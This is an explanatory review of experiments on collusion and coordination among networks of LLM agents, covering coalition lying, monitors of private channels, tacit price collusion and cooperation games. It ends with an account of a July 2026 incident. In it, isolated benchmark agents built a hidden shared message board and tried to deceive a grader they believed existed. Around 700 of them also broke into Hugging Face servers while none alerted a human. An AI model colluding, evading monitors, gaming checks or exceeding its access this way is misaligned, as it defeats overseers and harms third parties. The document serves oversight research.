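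When each liar lied about a different colleague, the joint reward fell further, but fewer agents believed any one claim. Belief often stayed low in the complete graph and the star, where no two agents are more than two edges apart. Nakamura and colleagues explain that honest agents could check a claim with nearby colleagues and reject it if the answers conflicted. The star did much worse in *NetSafe*, where the liar was at the hub and no colleague had special knowledge of the answer. In the meeting task, the colleague being lied about knows the truth, so a short path to that colleague is valuable.

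Nakamura and colleagues also tested three ways for a coalition to persuade others in the software task. In "helpful misdirection", colluders recommend a poor ticket to another agent as if it suited that agent. In an "authority nudge", they claim to be the organisers. In a "reciprocity trade", they present a choice that benefits themselves as a favour the other agent should return. The table shows the results averaged over three models. Lower regret means that the coalition did better for itself.

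| Graph | Coalition regret without persuasion | Misdirection | Authority | Reciprocity | Tests in which persuasion lowered regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 7.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7 of 9 |
| Complete graph | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 3 of 9 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3 of 9 |

Persuasion reduced coalition regret most in the star, but this apparent benefit could come from a few unlucky baseline runs. Without persuasion, coalitions in the star had the highest regret, and with it, regret averaged about 5 in all three graphs. Each figure for a single model comes from only five scenarios, and these varied enormously. For example, GPT-4o-mini's coalition regret in the star ranged from 0 to 20 without persuasion.

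Persuasion lowered the coalition's regret in only 13 of 27 tests, which covered three tactics in each of nine combinations of model and graph. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that persuasion generally helps the coalition because at least one tactic lowered regret in eight of the nine combinations, but luck alone would produce this in roughly seven. In the worst cases, persuasion more than doubled the coalition's regret because the colluders all went for the same attractive ticket.

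### Coalitions that control a resource

In the hospital task, the coalition's membership mattered a great deal. The graph was always complete, and the colluders usually also had a private channel. Some coalitions consisted only of departments, while others included the provisioner, who controls supplies the departments need.

When Nakamura and colleagues told coalitions to benefit themselves without visibly harming the team, coalitions that included the provisioner had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale, while coalitions of departments alone had a regret of 0.20 to 0.32. Overall regret stayed close to that of an honest team in both cases, so an overseer watching only the team's total result would have seen nothing unusual. When told to damage the team even at their own expense, coalitions with the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Departments alone raised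 it to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models, and hardly at all with Kimi-K2.

The communication graph does not show this kind of power. The provisioner has as many edges as any department, but it can withhold supplies without persuading anyone. If one of the nine auditors could release payments, an overseer would have reason to watch that auditor closely even if it were at the end of a chain.

### Reading messages and checking claims

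Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, a monitor model reads the private channel and reports any coalition planning on the public channel. They ran 40 scenarios of the software task with GPT-5.4-mini and told two agents to collude in each. Coalition advantage fell from 3.80 without the monitor to 0.42 with it. The confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 0.71 to 6.06, but it excludes zero.

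The monitor leaves the edge in place but makes it no longer private, which works only if the overseer knows about the channel and can read it. The monitor is also instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, even a harmless one, so it would flag many honest pairs like the uninstructed one above.

The second remedy gives every agent an unalterable record of the colleague's true availability. The number of agents that accepted the false claim fell from 8 of 40 to none, even though the liars sent about as many messages as before. Adding a trusted source that everyone can read may be easier than finding a graph that stops lies, at least when a reliable record exists.

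Both tests were easier than real oversight in two important ways. The researchers knew who was in the coalition, and the agents made their choices only once, so the colluders had no time to learn how to avoid the monitor.

### Coalitions with and without a leader

In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave coalitions time to adapt. They simulated a social network of 1,000 agents, 100 of them malicious, and repeated each experiment ten times. The malicious agents tried to spread false news or, in a second setting, to promote dishonest sellers in an online shop. Most runs used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

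In the centralised coalition, a leader watched the group's progress and broadcast tasks to the other members. In the decentralised one, each member could recognise posts by fellow members and decided for itself whether to support them. Ren and colleagues measured harm by honest users' responses to the false posts, such as likes and reposts, and by the dishonest sellers' sales and profits. The decentralised coalition did more harm in both settings, and again in the false news setting with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Ren and colleagues show the difference in charts but do not state its size. They think it arose because members without a leader tried more tactics, while those with a leader behaved more and more alike.

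The leader in this experiment was the hub of a star graph and also decided what the others should do, so comparing its coalition with the decentralised one does not isolate the effect of the graph. A small model may be a poor leader, and a better one might have ordered its members to try different tactics. Members of the decentralised coalition could also read one another's reflections on what had worked, which amounts to a shared message board. When Ren and colleagues removed these shared reflections, the coalition did less harm and adapted less well.

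The result does not conflict with Lindelauf and colleagues' prediction that a star suits a closely watched coalition, because their model does not include variety of tactics. Ren and colleagues told the malicious agents what to do, so their study did not test whether such a coalition would form by itself.

They tested three countermeasures. Warning labels on every malicious post stopped most of the spread, but this assumed perfect detection, and the malicious agents responded by writing more new posts and choosing their words more carefully. Advising honest users to check sources helped less. Finally, GPT-4 periodically inspected agents' behaviour and banned those it judged malicious. Its accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second inspection to 91.3% at the tenth, as the remaining malicious agents saw who had been banned and began to imitate ordinary users. These figures make the detector look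 better than it was, because 90% of the agents were honest and a detector that never banned anyone would have been right about 90% of the time. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren et al., 2026), a later study of financial fraud, also found that malicious agents adapted to countermeasures.

### Collusion through public prices

Economists use the term "tacit collusion" for collusion in which firms never discuss their pact. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as collusion that relies only on public market information, such as rivals' prices. In a communication graph, a public price list is a shared message board where each seller can post only a price.

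Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the first experiment of this kind with LLMs. According to Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, two GPT-4 agents in that experiment set prices for 300 periods. Each could see both prices, its own sales and profit, and its own notes from the previous period, but they could not talk to each other. Prices ended above the competitive level with both of two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. With a prompt that warned against undermining profitability, profits often approached monopoly levels.

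The agents' notes suggested concern about a price war. To test whether this concern affected their pricing, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and continued the runs. The agent then chose a higher price. The prospect of a price war resembles the threat of punishment that sustains cooperation in Wolitzky's model, except that these sellers observe one another through prices.

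Later experiments show that the effect depends heavily on the model and the prompt. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompt about protecting profitability, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs and the monopoly level in about 5%. With a prompt describing the benefits of undercutting a rival, prices exceeded the competitive level in only 29% of runs. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that pairs of identical, patient agents sustain high prices. Differences between agents generally weaken collusion, but differences in model size can strengthen it because the larger model may set a high price that the smaller one follows.

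Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with and without direct communication. Three to eight agents sold goods after paying the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

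The back-channel result is the clearer of the two, because the agents stated their agreement in words. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because competition also leads sellers with the same product and costs to a single price, since any seller who charges more loses its customers. Competition drives that price close to cost, while a cartel keeps it well above. Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion but does not report how high the matched prices were, how many games it ran or which models played.

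Another study makes Anthropic's interpretation plausible. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also tested sellers of identical goods, using two agents running Gemini 3 Flash. When the agents could see each other's past prices and set a new price every period, they kept about 85% of the difference between cost and the most that customers would pay, compared with almost none under full competition.

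### What happens when an edge is removed

These results show limits to what a developer can achieve by cutting channels. Suppose a company puts its nine auditors in a star, so that no two outer auditors can talk privately, but publishes everyone's weekly count of rejected invoices. The star has only eight channels, but all 36 pairs of auditors can signal to each other through the published counts. If the company investigates only auditors who reject far fewer invoices than average, an auditor who wants to save effort can reject slightly fewer each week and watch whether the others follow. If they do, the average falls too, and nobody is investigated.

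Removing some channels can also move collusion to those that remain. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports on a simulated auction in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message each other. None of the prompts suggested coordination. Another model, o3, judged that between 19% and 75% of games had serious collusion, depending on which of 13 models was playing. The experimenters then disabled messages between traders in the same role, which removed 6 of the 15 possible edges and left only those between buyers and sellers.

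Sellers then made deals with buyers. One seller running Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed to ask for 40 while a buyer bid 64. Their trades settled halfway, at 52, which helped the pair get ahead of their rivals. The report gives examples of such deals but no rates, so it doesn't show whether the restriction reduced collusion overall. The agents' prompts also said that a separate system handled risk checks, which may have made them less cautious.

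A developer could also hide the public information. Bichler and colleagues tried this in a market where two agents sold slightly different products. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit, the agents' prices started close to 1. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved this figure. So did replacing the full price history with a summary, and doing both lowered it further. Each version had only five runs, which varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Hiding prices should also make sellers slower to notice when a rival breaks the pact, which makes cheating more attractive.

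Prices can stay high even when an agent cannot see its rival's. In another of their tests, customers all bought from the cheaper of two sellers, the cost was 0.10 and the highest possible price was 0.36. When both agents could see each other's prices, the market price averaged about 0.36 in the final 100 periods. When one agent could not see its rival's price, the average was 0.26, still far above the top of the competitive range, 0.126. Each result comes from a single run. The agent without price information learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, since a seller that makes every sale knows its rival charged more, and one that makes exactly half knows the prices were equal.

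Similarly, hiding the table of rejected invoices would not fully isolate the auditors. An auditor that rejects very few invoices and never faces an investigation can infer that the others are rejecting few too. The company could prevent this by basing investigations on a random sample of invoices, so that an auditor's risk no longer depends on what its colleagues do.

Changing incentives also worked better than warnings in Garra's experiments. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging sellers the expected cost of legal damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a seller that priced at random pushed them below the benchmark for that market. Adding a seller of the same kind as the others may not help. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three agents repeatedly undercut one another, while four settled at the highest possible price.

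Cutting a private channel also removes evidence that an overseer could use. Anthropic's agents wrote out their agreement on the back-channel, and the monitor in *Colosseum* could expose a coalition because the colluders had written down their plans. Agents that collude tacitly leave only a series of prices or decisions, which may look much like those of honest agents responding to the same conditions.

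## Experiments on defection and agreement in networks of LLM agents

Game theory predicts that extra edges strengthen agreements among agents that remember and punish cheating, but weaken cooperation among agents that copy successful neighbours. Experiments have not settled which prediction fits LLM agents, because few vary the graph. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), for example, three agents who all see the full history play a repeated public goods game, in which each decides whether to pay for something that benefits the group.

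### Prisoner's dilemmas on fixed graphs

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), 50 agents played this game with each of their neighbours for 20 rounds. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one agent defected, it got 5 points and the cooperator got none. The agents ran Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and each had a personality type in its prompt. Agents had about four neighbours on average in every graph.

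The table shows how often both players cooperated. The last two rows come from larger teams.

| Run | Four neighbours each | Ring lattice, 10% rewired | Ring lattice, 50% rewired | Graph with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, seed 1 | 47.8% | 45.6% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| 50 agents, seed 2 | 64.6% | 62.7% | 58.1% | 54.5% |
| 50 agents, seed 3 | 52.1% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| 100 agents | 55.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
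| 300 agents | 55.0% | 49.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% |

The graph with four neighbours per agent came first in all five rows, which is unlikely to be luck. But the differences were modest, with graphs in the same row never more than about 11 points apart. Changing the random seed, which determined the edges and the placement of personalities, moved the result for one type of graph by up to 21 points.

Qiu's explanation, that tight clusters protect cooperators and long-range edges expose them to distant defectors, does not fit the published properties of the graphs. In the winning graph, only 9% of the possible links between an agent's neighbours existed, the lowest share of the four. In a ring lattice where each agent has four neighbours, the share would be 50%, and paths would be about twice as long as those Qiu reports. The winning graph was therefore almost certainly a random graph in which every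 agent had the same number of neighbours. Unequal numbers of neighbours may be what lowers cooperation, since the graph with hubs came last in four of the five rows, but Qiu did not test this.

The pattern also depends on the model. Agents running a small Gemma model cooperated most in the graph with hubs (18.2%, compared with 13.2% to 14.3% in the others), and agents running a small Qwen model rarely cooperated in any graph.

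The hubs' personalities made a larger difference. When Qiu gave the five best-connected agents a personality described as sensitive to others' needs, mutual cooperation rose from 43.8% to 67.5%. With a goal-driven, controlling personality, it fell to 28.0%. Qiu did not try the same personalities on five poorly connected agents, so part of the effect may not depend on the agents' positions in the network.

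Wolitzky's model of punishment assumes that agents react to past betrayals, but Qiu's agents hardly did. Removing the record of earlier games from their prompts barely changed cooperation, whereas cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% without the line stating how many neighbours had cooperated. The agents seem to have followed the majority of their neighbours, so the experiment is a poor test of Wolitzky's model.

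In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 625 agents on a lattice where they averaged four neighbours each and 604 on an uneven graph where they had between 2 and 16. Each agent received 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. Agents running Llama 4 cooperated 29.1% of the time on the lattice and 31.4% on the uneven graph. When the program reshuffled neighbours each round, the rate fell to 23.8% on the lattice and rose to 36.1% on the uneven graph, so keeping the same neighbours had no consistent effect. Cooperation rates differed markedly across nine models tested on the same lattice.

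In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents played 16 rounds of a public goods game in which cooperating cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. Agents could add and drop neighbours, so the experimenters set only the starting graph. Teams that mixed four small models cooperated in 66% of choices when they started in a rewired ring lattice (6.25 neighbours per agent on average), 70% in a graph with hubs (3.5) and 76% in a random graph (2.5). Fardnia and colleagues credit the random structure, but the graphs also differed in number of neighbours. The effect of the starting graph varied by model. Teams of Gemma 3 cooperated far more from the random start than from the lattice (76% against 19%), while teams of Llama 3 cooperated less (86% against 100%).

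These studies don't support ranking graphs by how much their agents defect. Networks in which agents had unequal numbers of neighbours showed slightly less cooperation in most of Qiu's runs but slightly more in the larger experiment. None of the studies compared a plain star, a ring and a hierarchy.

### Limits in the channel and limits in the prompt

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) compares a ring and a star in a stag hunt game. Four agents each send one word and then choose what to hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. Hunting a hare always earns 3 points, and anyone who hunts the stag while another agent hunts a hare gets nothing. Abandoning the joint plan to hunt a hare is therefore safe, but it earns less than a successful stag hunt.

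El Mir and colleagues limited which words each agent could see. In half of the conditions, they also told the agents about the limit. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag, across 20 five-round games per condition.

| | All words visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told what they can see | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents not told | 100% | 100% | 80% |

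El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapses because agents reason about hidden information, not because they lack it. The second row shows that agents can coordinate with fewer messages. But the prompts that described the visibility limit differed from the others in other ways. They also included a suggestion to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", while the other prompts left out the number of players. A fairer test would add one neutral sentence about visibility and change nothing else.

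They also tested a star network with one agent that always promised to hunt the stag and then hunted a hare. The honest agents hunted the stag in 13% of their choices when this agent was the hub and 28% when it was an outer agent. The figure was 24% in a star with no such agent, so only the lying hub seems to have reduced stag hunting.

Developers easily confuse communication limits enforced by the code that delivers messages with limits stated in a prompt, which an agent may follow, misread or ignore. The experiment separates these two kinds of limit.

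Anthropic tested a hierarchy that existed only in the prompt. Swarms of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams, a second prescribed the types of team, and a third named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompt made little difference. However, all the games were bad, so their quality was unlikely to reveal a benefit, and the published figures on how much code the agents merged are averages over the three prompts.

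The CEO prompt was intended to create a star graph, but it did not change the communication channels. Any worker could still read the forum, write to any other worker there and propose changes to the shared code. The result is therefore weak evidence about an enforced hierarchy, in which the software would deliver workers' messages only to their manager and let only the manager merge their work.

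Suppose the invoice company tells its nine auditors that one of them is the manager, but lets them all post on one board. Two auditors willing to approve invoices unread may also be willing to ignore the instruction to report to the manager. If the code lets them message only the manager, their willingness matters less, because they can propose the scheme to each other only through the manager or some unofficial route.

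### How a network settles on a name

Agents may also fail to agree even when nobody gains by cheating. An honest team might need to agree on a file format, or a coalition on a code word. Researchers study this problem with the naming game, in which each player tries to choose the same name as a partner.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the game 432 times with 16 agents on eight fixed graphs, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each round had four steps:

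1. The program picked one edge at random, and the two agents it connected played.
2. Each agent read the results of its own last 2, 5 or 10 games, then chose one of ten letters without seeing its partner's choice.
3. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50.
4. Each agent added the result to its memory and dropped the oldest one if the memory was full.

A run lasted 1,600 rounds, or about 200 games per agent. Each agent aimed to maximise its own score, so agents earned nothing extra for agreement across the whole group.

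Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call four of the graphs "decentralised" and four "centralised". Every agent in every graph has three neighbours, so none of the graphs is a star. "Clustered" would describe the centralised graphs better, because they have longer paths and more tightly knit clusters.

| Memory | Rounds to settle, decentralised | Rounds to settle, centralised | Final matches, decentralised | Final matches, centralised |
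|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 games | 419 | 926 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 10 games | 615 | 190 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

With longer memory, agents settled more slowly in the decentralised graphs and faster in the centralised ones. In a decentralised graph, an agent keeps meeting partners influenced by different parts of the network, and a long memory preserves outdated choices. In a cluster, the same few partners repeat the same letter, so a long memory quickly confirms it.

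A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, even if that level is several letters. The centralised graphs ended with more letters in use at every memory length, so although they settled quickly with long memories, their agents often remained split between different letters.

A high rate of matches can hide such a division. A network of 16 agents with three neighbours each has 24 edges. If two halves of the team joined by only two edges settled on different letters, 22 of the 24 pairs would still match, or 92%. The agents at the ends of the two joining edges would have the most failures. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents bridging different parts of the network did match their partners less often in all eight graphs.

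A company that wants one shared format should check the whole team, because most pairs may work well together even while the team remains split. Similarly, a code word that an overseer finds in one cluster may not be used in another.

### Committed minorities

In earlier naming games, any agent could meet any other. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, drew random pairs from 24 agents, which is equivalent to using a complete graph. Each agent saw only the results of its own last five games, and its prompt did not mention a wider population. Groups still settled on one name, and in some cases they favoured a particular name even though individual agents had no initial preference for it.

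In the next experiment, a committed minority of agents that always used a different name joined groups that had already agreed on one. Above a critical size, the minority converted everyone else. That size ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending largely on the model, and names that groups tended to favour were harder to overturn.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured the critical size on sparse networks of 10,000 agents. Querying a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they used tables recording how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after any sequence of five games. On a network with large hubs, the median critical size was

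- 2.6% if the committed agents occupied the best-connected positions,
- 16.0% if they occupied random positions, and
- 34.9% if they occupied the least-connected positions.

Hubs take part in more games, so a committed hub repeats its word to more agents. On a network with more evenly distributed connections, the three figures were closer together, at 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%.

Sparse networks were usually easier to convert than complete graphs, but this depended on the model. With Phi-4, randomly placed agents had to make up a median of 28.8% of a complete graph to overturn the favoured word, and 12.8% of a network where each agent had four neighbours. With Llama 3.1, they had to make up 23.7% of the complete graph and 30.7% of the sparse network.

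A coalition that wanted to change a team's habits would therefore do best to control its hubs. An overseer could use the same advantage by placing agents with fixed, honest behaviour in those positions. But changing a word does an agent no harm and breaks no rule, so these percentages should not apply to a proposal to approve invoices without reading them.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reports on a study that first appeared in 2024, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia). Every agent starts with one of two meaningless options. The program then picks one agent at a time, lists the current choices of all the others and prompts it to choose again. The agents cannot send messages and have no memory of earlier rounds. The list works like a shared message board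 on which an agent can post only its choice.

De Marzo and colleagues found that, for most models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where *m* is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. The number *β*, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents prefer the first option, so *m* is 0.2. An agent with *β* = 3 chooses it 77% of the time, and the majority grows. An agent with *β* = 0.5 chooses it only 55% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink.

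For most models, *β* fell as groups grew, which limited how large a group could be and still agree in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest group tested. A later analysis, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), argues that the limit arises because models have trouble spotting a narrow majority in a long list, although they recognise a large majority in a group of any size. If so, printing a simple tally might raise the limit.

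The experiment doesn't show how the graph affects agreement, because every agent always saw all the others. The options also had no downsides, and there was no correct answer.

Groups of agents can agree on the wrong answer. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent supported the right one. The agents discussed the case and voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

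Missing edges cannot explain these failures, because the agents could talk to one another. An agent can leave its decisive fact out of the discussion, or mention it once and give way when three other agents agree on something else. Adding channels would not help with either problem, but asking each agent to list its private facts before anyone states a preference might help.

### Copies that act alike without an edge

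Some coordinated behaviour needs no communication. When 30 copies of one model came online together in an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop".

An LLM turns the text in its context into probabilities for what to write next, so copies with the same weights and context have the same probabilities. If one name has a 60% chance, about 18 of 30 copies will choose it, although each draws its answer separately. An overseer who did not expect so many matching answers could mistake them for a secret agreement.

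Copies can also defect together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic does not report how many games it ran or whether the agents knew when a game would end. The result is still evidence against the idea that copies will keep to a pact because each expects the others to choose as it does. Agents that act alike will keep a pact for this reason only if they also take their similarity into account when choosing, and these agents apparently did not.

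The communication graph controls which information passes between agents, so it cannot remove a tendency they all had from the start. If the nine auditors are copies of a model that misreads a certain invoice format, all nine may misread it, even with no edges between them. Voting doesn't help either, because copies that share a mistake vote for it.

A graph can make copies of the same model behave less alike by giving them different experiences. In the experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the standard deviation of the agents' individual cooperation rates was 0.069 on the lattice, where their positions were similar, and 0.148 on the uneven graph. Using different models, the more obvious way to make agents differ, may have little effect when a decision is simple. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 game histories from their Gemini agents to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and each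 chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time.

This similarity lets an overseer learn a lot about a whole team by testing a single copy in the situations the others will face. But cutting the edges between copies can make their shared habits more harmful. When Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run they submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for such cases, which would add a channel connecting them all.

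## Incidents in which isolated agents built their own message boards

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them came to share a message board, and about 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

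Wijk and colleagues give the fullest account of who communicated with whom. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a probable author in the transcripts, so their record of the communication graph is close to complete.

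Their interpretation of that record is less reliable. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They caught some of these agents' errors and expect they missed others. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they point out.

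### From no edges to a shared board

The intended communication graph had no edges. But all the agents downloaded software from the same internal service, and some discovered that they could leave text there for others to read. On July 8, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of July 13, the board held over 70,000 messages and files. Its 1,200 participants formed about 719,000 pairs that could exchange messages.

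The epidemic models describe this growth poorly. An agent could find the board on the shared service without hearing about it from a neighbour, and many later participants came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11.

The agents that joined were also atypical. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined more often. Most participants seem to have found the board because they were stuck and had time to keep looking.

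### Coordinators, delegation and teams

Any participant could read the whole board, but agents also used it to talk to particular agents. Of about 63,000 text messages, at least 39% were replies that named a sender or a recipient. When the list of messages became too long to read comfortably, some agents set up folders as personal mailboxes. Other agents could still open these folders, and at least one copied the idea after looking inside another agent's mailbox.

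OpenAI had given the same task to several agents at once, and some of these "exact duplicates" found one another and formed teams. About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget joined. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began to divide up the work, becoming the board's first major coordinator.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its influence reached further because agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

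Nobody had told the July coordinator to lead, unlike the CEO in Anthropic's game-building experiment. It was at the top of a hierarchy of assignments, but the communication graph was still all-to-all.

The coordinator gave out some assignments through a middle layer of recruiters. These were long-running agents, which it asked to find agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to try experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. One agent agreed, then tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. A recruiter pressed it to honour its commitment, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others.

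The threat of losing future help, which sustains cooperation in Wolitzky's model, cannot explain why agents that were about to finish volunteered. Wijk and colleagues also found few explicit trades and did not notice agents deliberately living off others' work. Many volunteers had little to lose by helping because they believed that they had already disqualified themselves. Agents did sometimes weigh what they could lose. The agent that first proposed one risky experiment cancelled its own trial minutes before finishing because it judged the danger to its task too great.

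The agents also developed rules for working together, including named owners for shared files and messages that meant "hold" or "veto". In one team, the owner of a file stopped responding, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan.

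On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. That same morning, agents began signing important messages cryptographically, which is the remedy for this problem in the theory of Byzantine faults. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although one agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it.

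### A shared mistake

Much of this effort went into deceiving a check that did not exist. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and reject any they had not earned in the intended way. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, when they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

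This resembles an error cascade, and the founder did pass the belief on to its successor. But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, which gave them the idea. About 95% of the agents ran the same internal research model. Copies of one model often reach the same wrong conclusion independently, and many of these agents may have done so.

Agents also spread smaller errors through the board and sometimes corrected them there. Their working environments occasionally restarted, and one agent claimed to have found a pattern that predicted the next wave of restarts. When that wave didn't come, other agents quickly rejected the theory. A different agent later made a forecast that persuaded several others to hurry their plans before anyone could know it was wrong. The belief about the scorer lasted longer, probably because no event on the board could contradict it.

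### How the attack spread

Some agents thought that data held by Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. Early on July 11, one of them posted a way to obtain such data, and another confirmed that it worked. At that point about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, and the share soon passed 90%. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

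The figure of over 90% refers to the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and it counts any participation, however brief. At least 480 of these agents joined, so at most about 220 of the roughly 670 other agents that used the board at some time did. Many of those 670 may have finished too early or arrived too late to join, so comparing the two groups' participation rates would not be fair.

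The sudden rise would fit complex contagion, but it would also fit agents reacting separately to a useful result that all of them could read. The reasons they gave lean towards the second explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
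- 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help their peers.

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out influences, including seeing hundreds of others already taking part. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue.

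Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may therefore have been unusually easy to persuade. The over 90% figure describes this self-selected group and is weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages.

There is also no comparison group of similar agents without a board. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents used the board to achieve things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. This is fairly clear for some experiments, because the information arrived only after the agent that ran them had stopped, so another agent had to read it. It is harder to judge for the rest. Anderson notes that Anthropic found that coordinated and separate agents discover similar numbers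 of software flaws when they use the same number of tokens.

Agents on the board occasionally restrained one another. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. A colleague vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Alerting a human would have helped an overseer most, but across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered doing so and none that tried.

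### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously. All eleven agents that the analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. Activity then fell sharply, and the attack had largely faded by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

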